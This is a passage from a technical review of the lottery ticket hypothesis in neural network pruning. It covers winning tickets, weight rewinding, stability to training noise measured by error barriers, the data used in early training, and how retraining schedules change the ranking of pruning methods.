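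At a learning rate of 0.0001, three Conv-2 networks with dropout learned nothing useful until pruning had removed roughly three quarters of their weights, after which all three began to learn. Magnitude pruning had ranked the weights using runs that failed, so it's hard to see what useful information the ranking could have contained. Frankle and Carbin left open whether removing the same number of weights at random would have worked as well.

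Changing the optimiser weakened the pattern but did not remove it. With plain SGD, the full Conv networks were typically 2 to 3 points less accurate than with Adam. Frankle and Carbin found winning tickets at every SGD learning rate they reported, but in Conv-2 and Conv-4 accuracy first fell with pruning and only later rose to the original level. At the highest Adam learning rates, accuracy rose only briefly as pruning continued, and Conv-6 did not train any faster.

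A more recent experiment gives stronger evidence that the starting weights matter than that pruning improves accuracy. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) applied iterative pruning to a small convolutional network that reached 84.87% accuracy on CIFAR-10 before pruning. At 10% density, the network reached 83.72% from its original starting weights and 80.92% from new ones, a gap of 2.8 points. Pruning improved on the full network by at most 0.4 points, at 70% density, and at 10% density even the network with its original starting weights was more than a point less accurate than the full one.

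### VGG-19 and ResNet-20: the learning rate problem

At the standard learning rate of 0.1, Frankle and Carbin found no winning tickets in the deeper networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-20, and subnetworks with their original starting weights did no better than reinitialised ones. At a rate of 0.01, they again found winning tickets, which did better than reinitialised subnetworks. Without warmup, none of the intermediate rates they tried worked for either network.

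Both networks normally reach higher accuracy at a learning rate of 0.1 than at a lower rate. Warmup was an attempt to get this benefit without the high rate's effect on the first steps of training. It succeeded for VGG-19. When the rate rose linearly to 0.1 over the first 10,000 of 112,000 steps, there were winning tickets down to 1.5% density, or about 300,000 of 20 million weights.

Warmup helped less with ResNet-20. It made it possible to find winning tickets at a learning rate of 0.03, down to 11.8% density, but no amount of warmup produced one at 0.1. The network barely trained at 0.03, because warmup took the first 20,000 of the 30,000 steps and the schedule cut the rate at step 20,000. The average rate during warmup was about 0.015.

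Frankle and colleagues later repeated these comparisons, using VGG-16 instead of VGG-19 and training ResNet-20 for longer. All the subnetworks in the table start from step 0, and the last three columns give their test accuracy in per cent.

| Network and peak learning rate | Density | Full network | Pruned, original start | Pruned, new start | Random connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, 0.1 | 16.8% | 91.7 | 88.5 | 88.8 | 88.6 |
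| ResNet-20, 0.01 | 8.6% | 88.8 | 89.0 | 84.7 | 85.7 |
| ResNet-20, 0.03 with warmup | 8.6% | 89.7 | 89.6 | 85.6 | 85.7 |
| VGG-16, 0.1 | 1.5% | 93.7 | 90.9 | 91.0 | 89.4 |
| VGG-16, 0.01 | 5.5% | 91.7 | 91.6 | 90.2 | 90.1 |
| VGG-16, 0.1 with warmup | 1.5% | 93.4 | 93.2 | 90.7 | 90.1 |

The VGG-16 result with warmup is the most convincing in the table. Warmup lowers the full network's accuracy by only 0.3 points, and a subnetwork with 1.5% of the weights comes within 0.2 points of that accuracy, while both controls fall about 3 points short.

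The results for ResNet-20 are much weaker. At a learning rate of 0.01, the winning ticket matches the full network, but the full network is 2.9 points below its usual accuracy. The ticket's 89.0% is hardly better than the 88.6% that a network with random connections and twice as many remaining weights reached at the standard rate. The ticket beats its own reinitialised copy by 4.3 points, so the starting values clearly matter at the low rate, but they would have been of almost no benefit to someone who wanted an accurate sparse ResNet-20.

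Ma and colleagues objected that the accuracy a ticket must match depends on how well the full network trained, and that a low learning rate or a short run lowers that accuracy. They trained ResNet-20 at a rate of 0.005, first for about 78 epochs, as in the original experiments, and then for 160. The longer run raised the full network from 88.0% to 89.6% but the ticket only from 87.1% to 87.4%, so the shortfall grew from 0.9 points to 2.2. With 160 epochs at a rate of 0.1, the full network reached 92.3%. At the lower rate, the ticket still beat its reinitialised copy by 6.8 points in the short run and 4.5 in the long one. These results are evidence against the claim that the subnetworks match a well-trained network, but much weaker evidence against the claim that starting values matter at low rates.

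The learning rate is also central to the dispute with *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* over whether the original starting weights help. Frankle and colleagues later got matching subnetworks at the standard learning rate by rewinding the weights to their values at an early training step, but those subnetworks no longer start from random values.

### What the controls establish

Random reinitialisation lowered the accuracy of the pruned networks in LeNet, in all three Conv networks, and in the deeper networks at low learning rates or with warmup, so the starting weights mattered. This control shows that the mask and the starting weights work as a pair. It doesn't quite show that the original weights were a lucky draw, because the mask came from training that began with those weights and was not made for the new ones. Another initialisation, trained and pruned in the same way, would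 probably have produced its own winning ticket, as Frankle and Carbin's averages over five initialisations suggest. If so, networks of this size commonly contain winning sets of starting weights, and chance determines which connections hold them.

Frankle and Carbin compared reinitialised tickets with networks that had randomly chosen connections, to see what the mask contributes without its original weights. The reinitialised tickets did better in LeNet, but there was no notable difference in the convolutional networks. They explained this by saying that the useful part of an MNIST image is always in the same place, so a fully connected network benefits from keeping the connections to that area, whereas a convolutional filter passes over the whole image. The table above is roughly consistent with this, since the two controls are within a point of each other in five of its six rows.

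The share of weights that pruning leaves in each layer may also explain part of a ticket's success. *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) extends the experiments to Bayesian networks, which learn a range of plausible values for each weight. For ResNet-18 and VGG-11, shuffling the mask within each layer, which preserves these shares, gave accuracy comparable to the ticket's, as did drawing new starting weights. For a small image Transformer, the gap between the ticket and the random versions was much wider. In an early version of their paper, Frankle and Carbin also randomly rearranged the weights of their MNIST tickets. The resulting networks learned more slowly and were less accurate than the full network.

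Frankle and Carbin ran several further tests on LeNet to find out what was special about the starting weights. The surviving weights had a different distribution from the full set, with fewer values near zero in some layers. The overall spread of values was not the cause, because drawing new weights from the altered distribution worked little better than drawing them from the original one. Starting large was not enough either, since subnetworks pruned by size before any training did worse than reinitialised tickets. The exact values were not essential, because tickets still beat reinitialised networks after a fair amount of random noise was added to their starting weights.

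Frankle and Carbin found that weights in the winning ticket moved further during training than the other weights did. This is evidence against the idea that the winning weights start close to their final values, which would mean the ticket was partly trained before training began. They concluded that the starting values probably help because they suit the optimiser, the data and the network, for instance by placing the ticket where gradient descent makes good progress.

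"The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis: Finding Sparse, Trainable Neural Networks" acknowledges a bias in its measurement of how far winning-ticket weights move during training. Magnitude pruning keeps the weights that are large after training, so a weight that starts small can survive only by growing. This selection would therefore produce some of the extra movement even if movement had nothing to do with training well. The result is still good evidence that the tickets did not start out nearly trained, but it doesn't identify what made their starting values work.

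## Rewinding to an early training step, and stability to training noise

Warmup had produced winning tickets in VGG-19 at the standard peak learning rate, which suggested that a high rate is harmful only in the first steps of training. In *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) tried to bypass those steps more directly by running IMP with k above zero, returning the surviving weights to their values at step k, early in training. They called this rewinding, and used "resetting" for returning the weights to their initial values.

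On CIFAR-10 at the standard learning rate, where resetting weights to their initial values had failed, rewinding them to a very early training step produced subnetworks that were more accurate than the full network. This worked for VGG-19 rewound to step 100 of 112,000 and for ResNet-20 rewound to step 500 of 30,000.

Networks trained on ImageNet had to be rewound to a later point in training. With 30% of its weights left after one-shot pruning, ResNet-50 reached full accuracy when rewound to epoch 4 of 90. Inception-v3 needed epoch 6 of 171 at the same density. SqueezeNet, already very small by design, needed epoch 10 of 150 and had to keep half its weights. When rewound too early, it did not learn at all. In all three networks, resetting to step 0 or drawing new starting weights lowered accuracy at every level of pruning.

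Iterative pruning removed more weights, and ResNet-50 rewound to epoch 6 kept its full accuracy with 20% of its weights. In *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022) later removed about 90% of ResNet-50's weights without losing accuracy.

### The revised hypothesis

The 2019 paper restates the lottery ticket hypothesis to allow for rewinding. Suppose a dense network with random starting weights W₀ reaches accuracy a* in T* steps, and let W_k be its weights after k steps. According to the revised hypothesis, there is an early step k and a mask m for which the subnetwork m ⊙ W_k trains to accuracy a in T further steps, where

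- k ≪ T* (the rewinding step comes early),
- ‖m‖₀ ≪ |W₀| (far fewer weights),
- a ≥ a* (no loss of accuracy),
- T ≤ T* − k (no more training steps in total).

The last condition deducts the dense network's first k steps from the subnetwork's training. If the full run is 63,000 steps and k is 500, the subnetwork trains for 62,500. This also limits how late k can usefully be. In many of the experiments, accuracy fell again at the latest rewinding steps, probably because the subnetworks had too little training left to recover from pruning.

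The original hypothesis is the special case k = 0, so a success at k = 500 supports only the weaker claim. For the same reason, Frankle and colleagues call these subnetworks "matching" rather than "winning tickets". Weights at step 500 are no longer a random draw, because they have been trained by gradient descent for 500 steps alongside all the weights that the mask will later remove.

The original idea partly survives, since nearly all of training could in principle be sparse. The failures at k = 0 also don't prove that large networks lack winning tickets. Frankle and colleagues accepted that equally good subnetworks might exist at initialisation and that IMP might be unable to find them.

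### First attempts to measure stability

Frankle and colleagues suspected that a few hundred steps make such a difference because sparse networks are especially sensitive to noise early in training, when the learning rate is high and one bad step can send the network toward a different solution. They first tested this by measuring distances between trained weights. "Stability to data order" compared two copies of a subnetwork trained on the same examples in different orders. "Stability to pruning" compared a subnetwork trained alone with the same weights trained inside the full network.

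Two copies of a LeNet winning ticket trained with different data orders ended 20.7 units apart, against 58.6 for random subnetworks with the same number of weights in each layer. For ResNet-20 at the standard learning rate, where IMP found no winning tickets, copies of IMP subnetworks ended about as far apart as copies of random ones (66.4 against 66.7). The angle between the IMP copies' final weights was about 88 degrees, so they pointed in nearly unrelated directions. At the lower learning rate, where winning tickets reappeared, the distance was 7.1 for the tickets and 28.9 for random subnetworks, and the angle for the tickets was 16 degrees.

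As the rewinding point moved later, stability and accuracy improved together, most rapidly over the first 100 steps for VGG-19 and the first 500 for ResNet-20. But raw distances between weights are hard to interpret. A low learning rate moves all weights less, which brings even random subnetworks closer together, and there is no natural threshold below which two networks count as the same. Two networks can also be far apart and still behave alike.

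### Instability analysis

The 2020 paper *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* replaced the distance measure with a test of how well networks perform when their weights lie on the line between those of two trained copies. Frankle and colleagues call this test instability analysis, and it has four steps.

1. Train a network to step k and save its weights, W_k.
2. Make two copies and train both to the final step T with different SGD noise, meaning a different order of examples and different random changes to the images. Call the results W₁ and W₂.
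3. Form the networks on the straight line between them, αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, for values of α from 0 to 1.
4. Find the highest error on the line and subtract the mean error of the two end points.

Writing E(W) for the error of a network with weights W, the result is

error barrier = max over α of E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − ½[E(W₁) + E(W₂)].

The test for a subnetwork starts both copies from m ⊙ W_k instead. The deleted weights are zero in both copies, so they are also zero everywhere on the line between them.

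Each point on the line is a network. If a weight ends at 0.6 in one copy and 0.2 in the other, it is 0.4 in the network halfway between them. The experimenter makes these intermediate networks by mixing the weights, then measures their error rates without training them. The following example uses invented error rates, in per cent, for a network copied at two different steps.

| | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 |
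|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied at step 0 | 8.6 | 52.0 | 88.4 | 47.0 | 8.2 |
| Copied at step 2,000 | 8.5 | 8.9 | 9.3 | 9.0 | 8.3 |

The mean error of the end points is 8.4% in both rows. The error barrier is 88.4 − 8.4 = 80 percentage points in the first row and 9.3 − 8.4 = 0.9 in the second. The four trained networks have similar accuracy, but the barriers show that the first pair found different solutions, while the second pair ended in the same low-error region.

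Frankle and colleagues count a network as stable to SGD noise if its barrier is below 2 percentage points. This margin allows for measurement noise and is about as large as the increases in error that earlier researchers accepted along curved paths between networks. They tested 30 evenly spaced values of α and averaged over three initialisations with three runs each.

A "mode" is a minimum that training finds, and two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier on the straight line between them is about zero. Earlier work had connected separately trained networks by curved paths of almost constant error, so nearly every pair would pass a test that allowed curves. Later lottery ticket papers, including *Find A Winning Sign* (2025), use the same straight-line test.

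### When networks become stable

LeNet was the only full network that was stable from initialisation, with error rising by less than one percentage point along the line between the two trained networks. In the larger networks, error on the line rose to the level of random guessing. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the two trained networks are each about 92% accurate, but accuracy falls to about 10% between them.

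All of them became stable at some later step. The table gives Frankle and colleagues' results for the standard training settings, measured on test images.

| Network | Density of the pruned network | Matching at k = 0? | Pruned network stable from | Full network stable from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 3.5% | Yes | Step 0 | Step 0 |
| ResNet-20 | 16.8% | No | Step 500 | Step 2,000 |
| VGG-16 | 1.5% | No | Step 1,000 | Step 1,000 |
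| ResNet-50 | 30% (one-shot) | No | Epoch 5 | Epoch 18 |
| Inception-v3 | 30% (one-shot) | No | Epoch 6 | Epoch 28 |

The low-learning-rate and warmup versions of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 have subnetworks that match at k = 0, and these subnetworks were also stable at k = 0. Frankle and Carbin had chosen those settings purely because they yielded winning tickets, so this was an independent check on the link between matching and stability.

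On CIFAR-10, the full ResNet-20 becomes stable after 3% of training and its subnetwork after 0.8%. On ImageNet, the full ResNet-50 becomes stable after 20% of training and its subnetwork after about 5.5%. The paper describes pruned networks as stable sooner than full ones in every case, but the reported steps are the same for the full and pruned VGG-16.

The 30% densities on ImageNet come from one-shot pruning, so they are not the limit for IMP. The full ResNet-50 became stable later when error was measured on the training images instead of the test images, and the full Inception-v3 did not become stable on training error at any step tested. The two measures agreed on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

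Frankle and colleagues also checked whether barriers shrink for copies made at a later step simply because those copies have less training left in which to drift apart. They repeated the analysis for the full ResNet-20 and VGG-16, giving every pair of copies the full number of steps and restarting the learning rate schedule, and the barriers were indistinguishable from the earlier ones.

At k = 0, the subnetwork of ResNet-50 reached 73.7% accuracy against 76.1% for the full network, and Inception-v3's reached 75.7% against 78.1%. Subnetworks with random connections or new starting weights came within 0.6 points of these subnetworks. Accuracy rose as k increased, and the subnetworks of all four larger networks became matching at about the same step as they became stable. Their training error also fell, reaching zero for ResNet-20 and VGG-16, so rewinding helped the subnetworks fit the training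 images as well as classify new ones. The random controls for these four networks were neither stable nor matching at any rewinding step.

### Three ranges of density

These results come from one density per network, the lowest at which IMP worked for at least one k. For ResNet-20 and VGG-16, Frankle and colleagues also ran the experiment across the whole range of densities and found three regimes.

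| Which subnetworks match? | ResNet-20 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random pruning and IMP | Above 80% | Above 16.8% |
| Only IMP | 80% to 13.4% | 16.8% to 1.2% |
| Neither | Below 13.4% | Below 1.2% |

The first range contains the trivial sparsities, so only the middle range can provide evidence that IMP finds something special. In the lowest range, even IMP fails at every rewinding step tested.

The boundaries are approximate. IMP goes from 13.4% density directly to 10.7%, so the true limit for ResNet-20 could lie anywhere between the two.

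Much of the difference between VGG-16's limit (1.2% density) and ResNet-20's (13.4%) comes from the size of the original networks. At these limits, VGG-16 still has about 176,000 weights, and ResNet-20 has about 37,000.

As IMP removes more weights, the step at which its subnetworks become stable first moves earlier, then levels off, and finally moves later. For randomly pruned networks, this step only moves later, until the networks are not stable at any rewinding step.

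Stability and accuracy agree closely only in part of the middle range, from 51.2% to 13.4% of weights remaining for ResNet-20 and from 6.9% to 1.5% for VGG-16. Outside these ranges, a subnetwork can become stable at one step and matching at another.

### What the coincidence leaves open

The connection between stability to training noise and IMP's success is useful even if nobody can explain it. Before 2020, IMP seemed to work in some settings and fail in others for no clear reason. The error barrier between copies of a subnetwork trained with different noise separates the successes from the failures across five architectures, several learning rates and many rewinding steps. It also predicted that rewinding to a later step would make IMP succeed where it had failed.

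It's tempting to go further and treat stability and matching as equivalent. Paul, Chen and colleagues summarise the 2020 results in this way, saying that sparse subnetworks match if and only if they are stable. That is too strong, and the 2020 paper itself contains the exceptions:

- LeNet's random subnetworks showed only a slight rise in error on the line between copies, yet they did not match.
- Below 13.4% density, subnetworks of ResNet-20 became more accurate when they became stable, but never accurate enough to match.
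- At the low learning rate, subnetworks of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 stayed stable but stopped matching at the latest rewinding steps.

So stability isn't sufficient for full accuracy, nor is it necessary for networks with many weights to spare. The full ResNet-20, for example, reaches its own full accuracy from step 0 but is unstable until step 2,000. Similarly, Paul, Chen and colleagues found that after one round of pruning, with 80% of the weights left, the subnetwork matched the dense network's accuracy even when the dense network was not yet stable. This is because a network that large still has many good solutions. A very sparse network may have few, in which case noise that diverts its training would do more harm. This would explain why stability and full accuracy coincide mainly at low densities, but it is still a conjecture.

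The rewinding experiments can't show whether stability causes accuracy. Moving k from 0 to 500 makes training more stable, but it also starts the subnetwork from partly trained weights, which could explain both the stability and the accuracy. A better test would change the noise and leave the starting weights random. Maene, Li and Moens (2021), in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, did this with larger batches, which make each step less noisy, and found winning tickets in ResNet-20 at k = 0.

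### Instability without noise

The instability can also appear without SGD noise. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a network on the same examples in the same order, changing only the weights of one copy slightly at a chosen step. In a dense ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to create a barrier between them by the end.

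The same disturbance had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training, and after the halfway point only very large disturbances, about a tenth of the scale of the initial weights, still produced a barrier. So the step at which a network becomes stable depends on the size of the disturbance. Ordinary SGD noise is a disturbance of one particular size, and the 2% threshold sets a cutoff on a gradual change.

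Two networks that compute the same function can still have a barrier between them, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes a network's weights but not its output. Kwok and colleagues tried to remove this effect by reordering the neurons of one copy to match the other, but the barriers did not shrink. Their matching method may have missed a better ordering, but the copies also differed in their internal responses to images, a difference that reordering would not remove.

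Longer warmup, larger batches and a wider, shallower network all made training more stable. Even a wide network with ten times the usual warmup still had a barrier when disturbed at initialisation. These results suggest that the fragility comes mostly from the state of the network at the start, and that the order of the examples only triggers it. The experiments used dense networks and measured training loss instead of error, so they don't show how sparse networks would behave.

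### What the early steps supply

In *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) tried to identify what changes in the weights during the first few hundred steps to make them a suitable starting point. They damaged the rewound weights and checked whether the subnetworks still trained well. They worked mainly with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, where subnetworks at 16.8% density matched the full network's accuracy when rewound to step 500 or later, and gained almost nothing from rewinding to a point after step 2,000. The full network classifies 55% of test images correctly by step 400 and nearly 80% by step 2,000.

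Shuffling the weights within each layer eliminated the whole benefit of rewinding, at both step 500 and step 2,000. Shuffling preserves the distribution of weights in a layer, so a better distribution alone does not explain the benefit. Combining the signs of the weights at step 500 with their initial magnitudes was not enough to reproduce the benefit either.

At step 500, the subnetworks tolerated random noise in their weights of roughly half to one times the spread of the initial weights before they lost the benefit of rewinding, and at step 2,000 they tolerated even more. The benefit seems to depend on an approximate arrangement of particular weights, which is hard to produce without training.

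A toy experiment suggests what such an arrangement could contain. In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026), finished features are exact patterns of signs. At the rewinding point, the places that would end up holding a finished pattern were already within one wrong sign of it much more often than other places were. Sparse training then completed the patterns. ResNets may not work the same way.

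Frankle, Schwab and Morcos also asked how much the early steps depend on the task. They first trained the dense network on something else, then treated the result as the starting point for IMP on CIFAR-10:

- Guessing how far an image had been rotated, which needs no class labels, worked about as well as ordinary early training. But it took 40 epochs instead of 1.25, or 32 times as long.
- Blurred images with correct labels also worked after 40 epochs.
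- Blurring and rotation together failed for ResNet-20 but worked for VGG-13.
- Random class labels gave no benefit over resetting to step 0, and more than ten epochs of them did harm.

Correct labels therefore speed up the process but are not essential, and wrong labels prevent it. Training only the sparse subnetwork on rotations did not help either. The early steps seem to require the dense network, or at least a mask suited to the weights those steps produce.

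### How little data the early steps need

In *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet*, Paul, Larsen and colleagues (2022) kept the task the same but restricted which examples the network saw before the rewinding point. The search for the mask and the final sparse training used the full dataset. They tested ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100, and ResNet-56 on CINIC-10, a larger set of similar images with 180,000 for training. For each, they chose a rewinding step t* (400 for CIFAR-10 and 800 for the other two) from which IMP found matching subnetworks down to a density of at least 16.8%. They then halved t*, which gives too few steps when the network sees all the data, and varied the examples used in those steps.

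Small random subsets did as well as the full dataset over the same number of steps. For CIFAR-100, about 2,050 of the 50,000 training images (4.1%) were enough. In 400 steps with 128 images per batch, the network sees each of these images about 25 times, compared with about once when it trains on the full dataset.

Small random subsets matched the result from all the data at t*/2, not the better result at t*. At t*/2, subnetworks still fall short of the dense network. For CIFAR-10, "all the data" is also an overstatement, since 200 steps cover only 25,600 images, about half the training set.

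Choosing easy examples had a larger effect. Paul and colleagues scored each example's difficulty by subtracting the correct answer from the probabilities that a partly trained network gave to each class, taking the length of the resulting vector, and averaging over ten networks. A low score means the example is easy. If there are three classes and the first is correct, the correct answer is (1, 0, 0). A network that gives probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) is then off by (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), which has a length of 0.37, while one that gives (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) is off by (−0.9, 0.2, 0.7), which has a length of 1.16.

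On all three datasets, training on only the easiest examples for t*/2 steps produced starting points as good as training on all the data for t* steps. Training on the hardest examples produced worse starting points than training on random ones, and on CIFAR-10 it was hardly better than no early training. In ordinary training, by contrast, a dense network needs the hard examples to become accurate on new images.

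Training on easy examples also protected against wrong labels. When Paul and colleagues randomised the labels of half the CIFAR-10 images during the early phase, training on all the data or on a random subset gave a starting point no better than the random initialisation. Training on the easiest images still gave a better one. Mislabelled images are hard for networks to learn, so selecting easy images excludes most of them.

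None of this saves computation in its current form. For CIFAR-10, scoring the examples meant training ten networks for 7,800 steps each, a total of 78,000 steps, to shorten the early phase by 200 steps. A full training run takes 62,400. The experiment is useful because it narrows down what the early phase does. A few hundred steps on clear examples with mostly correct labels are enough for that phase, which doesn't need varied data or difficult cases.

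On CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10, the dense network's loss barrier at the rewinding point (the error barrier with loss in place of error) predicted the subnetwork's final accuracy better than the dense network's accuracy at that point did. Starting points with lower barriers gave better subnetworks, and easy examples lowered the barrier more than random ones did. This makes it less likely that easy examples helped simply by making the dense network more accurate by the rewinding point. Easy examples also produced larger gradients, probably by pulling the weights in similar directions, so their benefit did not come from smaller steps.

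This loosely ties the data results to stability. In all three settings, the dense network became linearly connected only after the first good rewinding point, so a partial reduction in its barrier was evidently enough for IMP to succeed.

Paul and colleagues restricted the data during warmup in a dense ResNet-20 with large batches and a high learning rate, and the easiest examples gave the worst results. This complicates the idea that rewinding and warmup both work by carrying the network safely through its unstable first steps, because easy examples should then help with both. The researchers suspected that the easiest examples did worst because warmup took up much more of the run than the few hundred steps before a rewinding point.

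## How the pruned network is retrained

Rewinding came out of the search for trainable subnetworks, but it can also recover the accuracy that a network loses when pruned. In *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning*, Renda, Frankle and Carbin (2020) compared it with fine-tuning, the standard method, and with a hybrid they called learning rate rewinding.

### Where each method starts

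Suppose the original training run lasts T epochs and ends with weights W_T, and the pruned network then trains for t more epochs. Fine-tuning starts from W_T and keeps the learning rate at the original schedule's final, lowest value. Weight rewinding returns the surviving weights to their values t epochs before the end, W_{T−t}, and repeats the last t epochs of the schedule. Learning rate rewinding repeats the same part of the schedule but starts from W_T.

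The original run of ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 lasted 182 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.1 until epoch 91, 0.01 until epoch 136 and 0.001 after that. The table shows what happens if the pruned network retrains for 137 epochs, restarting the schedule from epoch 45.

| Method | Starting weights | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Epoch 182 | 0.001 throughout |
| Weight rewinding | Epoch 45 | 0.1 for 46 epochs, 0.01 for 45, 0.001 for 46 |
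| Learning rate rewinding | Epoch 182 | 0.1 for 46 epochs, 0.01 for 45, 0.001 for 46 |
| Low-rate weight rewinding | Epoch 45 | 0.001 throughout |

Renda and colleagues added the last row as a control. The retraining time t also sets the rewinding point, which is now k = T − t, so longer retraining means rewinding further back. If t equals T, weight rewinding returns to the random initialisation. If t is 46 epochs or less in this example, the learning rate in the repeated part of the schedule never rises above 0.001, and learning rate rewinding is identical to fine-tuning.

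### Rewinding against fine-tuning

Renda and colleagues tested ten retraining durations on each of four main networks: ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and GNMT, an English-to-German translation network with 165 million weights. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations.

With mild one-shot pruning, all three methods kept the full network's accuracy, and learning rate rewinding usually exceeded it. With heavier pruning, fine-tuning lost the most accuracy, and learning rate rewinding was slightly more accurate than weight rewinding. The methods ranked in the same order with iterative pruning. With learning rate rewinding, ResNet-50 kept its full accuracy at 16.8% density. The best earlier method, which used reinforcement learning to decide how much of each layer to prune, had lost 0.02 points at 19.5% density. Weight rewinding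 nearly matched learning rate rewinding, except on GNMT at high sparsity.

Both kinds of rewinding beat fine-tuning when retraining took between 25% and 90% of the original training time, and retraining for about half that time was enough for most of the gain. Weight rewinding got worse as t approached T, consistent with the earlier failures at k = 0. This drop did not occur with structured pruning, where even new random weights did about as well as rewound ones. With unstructured pruning, new random weights did much worse than any other starting point.

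In the low-rate control, subnetworks that started from earlier weights but trained at the small constant learning rate did slightly worse than fine-tuned ones. The higher rate helped even without the earlier weights. This suggests that the benefit comes from the learning rate, although Renda and colleagues did not investigate why the higher rate helps. *Reproducibility Study* (2021) later re-ran all three methods independently.

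### The large learning rate

Le and Hua (2021), in *Network Pruning That Matters*, tested whether the retraining schedule had to come from the original run. They tried two schedules that raise the learning rate to its original peak during the first 10% of retraining. One then drops in steps, like the original schedule compressed into less time, and the other falls along a cosine curve. On CIFAR-10, both did about as well as learning rate rewinding or better, and all three beat fine-tuning. The gain over fine-tuning evidently came from the large learning rate rather than from anything specific to rewinding.

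Le and Hua suggest that pruning leaves a network in a poor local minimum and that large steps let it escape to a better one. Their accuracy figures are consistent with this explanation but don't test it directly.

A large learning rate also helps only if retraining is long enough. When Le and Hua restarted the learning rate at 0.1 for a pruned ResNet-34 on ImageNet, the network overtook fine-tuning only after about 45 epochs, compared with 20 epochs for a restart at 0.01. Zimmer, Spiegel and Pokutta (2021), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Retraining*, measured this trade-off on a ResNet-50 pruned in one shot and retrained very briefly. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent.

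| Schedule | 70% sparsity, 2 epochs | 70% sparsity, 10 epochs | 90% sparsity, 2 epochs | 90% sparsity, 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 73.51 | 74.44 | 56.75 | 64.61 |
| Learning rate rewinding | 73.50 | 74.45 | 56.75 | 64.60 |
| Cosine restart at the peak rate | 72.22 | 74.49 | 68.72 | 71.51 |
| Adaptive linear restart | 73.69 | 74.89 | 69.56 | 71.99 |

Learning rate rewinding does not improve accuracy here, evidently because the last ten epochs of the original schedule already use its smallest rate. At 90% sparsity, restarting at the peak rate raises accuracy by 7 points after ten epochs of retraining and by 12 after two. At 70% sparsity, the same restart lowers accuracy by more than a point after two epochs, because pruning did less damage and the network has no time to converge after the large steps.

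The adaptive schedule in the last row sets the starting rate by how much pruning changed the network. If W holds the weights before pruning, Wᵖ the weights after it, and s is the fraction just deleted, then

d₁ = ‖W − Wᵖ‖ / (‖W‖ √s),

where ‖·‖ is the length of the vector. This is 1 if all the weights were equally large and close to 0 if the deleted ones were tiny. For example, deleting the two smallest of the weights (3, 2, 1, 1) gives d₁ = 0.52. A second number, d₂, is the retraining time divided by the original training time, or 0.11 for 10 epochs out of 90. Retraining starts at the original rate multiplied by the larger of the two, 0.52 in this case, and falls in a straight line to zero.

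A good schedule also makes much of the repeated training unnecessary. On ResNet-56, Zimmer and colleagues matched the accuracy of the full procedure that Renda and colleagues recommend with only about 100 epochs of retraining in total. The full procedure retrains for 2,000 epochs to reach 90% sparsity and 3,600 to reach 98%.

### What this does to comparisons of pruning methods

Le and Hua showed that the way pruned networks are retrained can reverse the ranking of pruning methods. Papers that introduce a pruning method usually credit its accuracy to the rule for choosing what to delete, but they also differ in how they retrain. Le and Hua compared Taylor pruning, which deletes the filters whose removal it estimates will change the loss least, with deleting the same number of filters per layer at random. The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent, after 25 epochs of retraining.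 The full network has 76.15%.

| Choice of filters | Retraining | 30% of weights deleted | 44.5% of weights deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | Small constant rate | 75.48 | 74.50 |
| Random | Large rate, then decay | 75.54 | 74.91 |
| Taylor | Large rate, then decay | 75.67 | 75.22 |

With equal retraining, Taylor pruning does better than random deletion, though by no more than about 0.3 points, and Le and Hua ran each of their ImageNet experiments only once. Someone who saw only the first two rows might conclude the opposite. At the mildest level, with 11.4% of the weights deleted, Taylor pruning beat random deletion even with the worse schedule.

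Randomly pruned networks also equalled or slightly beat HRankPlus, another method for choosing which filters to prune, on CIFAR-10 with up to 87% of the weights deleted. But in those runs Le and Hua lowered the weight decay (a steady pull of all weights towards zero) and also changed the learning rate, so the learning-rate schedule may not fully explain the result.

Which weights are pruned still matters. When Le and Hua retrained networks in the same way, those pruned of their smallest filters outperformed those pruned of random filters. With unstructured pruning, the kind used in IMP, randomly pruned networks did well only at low sparsity and lost accuracy rapidly as sparsity rose.

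The retraining schedule also affects the dispute over whether to keep the trained weights. Two lightly pruned versions of ResNet-34 reached 72.96% and 72.50% on ImageNet after fine-tuning. *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* had reported 73.03% and 72.91% for the same two networks trained from scratch, which counted against keeping the trained weights. Le and Hua retrained with a larger learning rate and got 73.44% and 73.14%, above the from-scratch result for each network. *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* (2023) likewise concludes that pruning's advantage over training from scratch mostly disappears unless fine-tuning uses a larger learning rate.

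Le and Hua recommend comparing pruning methods either under the same retraining settings or under the best settings found for each. The second option seems fairer because the best learning rate depends on how much damage the pruning did. Some recent work follows it. *Small LLMs* (2026) tries five peak learning rates for every training run on its pruned language models, and *SPRUNN* (2026) selects a rate for its pruned ResNet-20, finding that accuracy peaks at 0.007. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) prunes language models gradually, starting with a small learning rate to protect the trained weights and raising it as the pruning begins to do damage.

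### Finding a mask and training its weights

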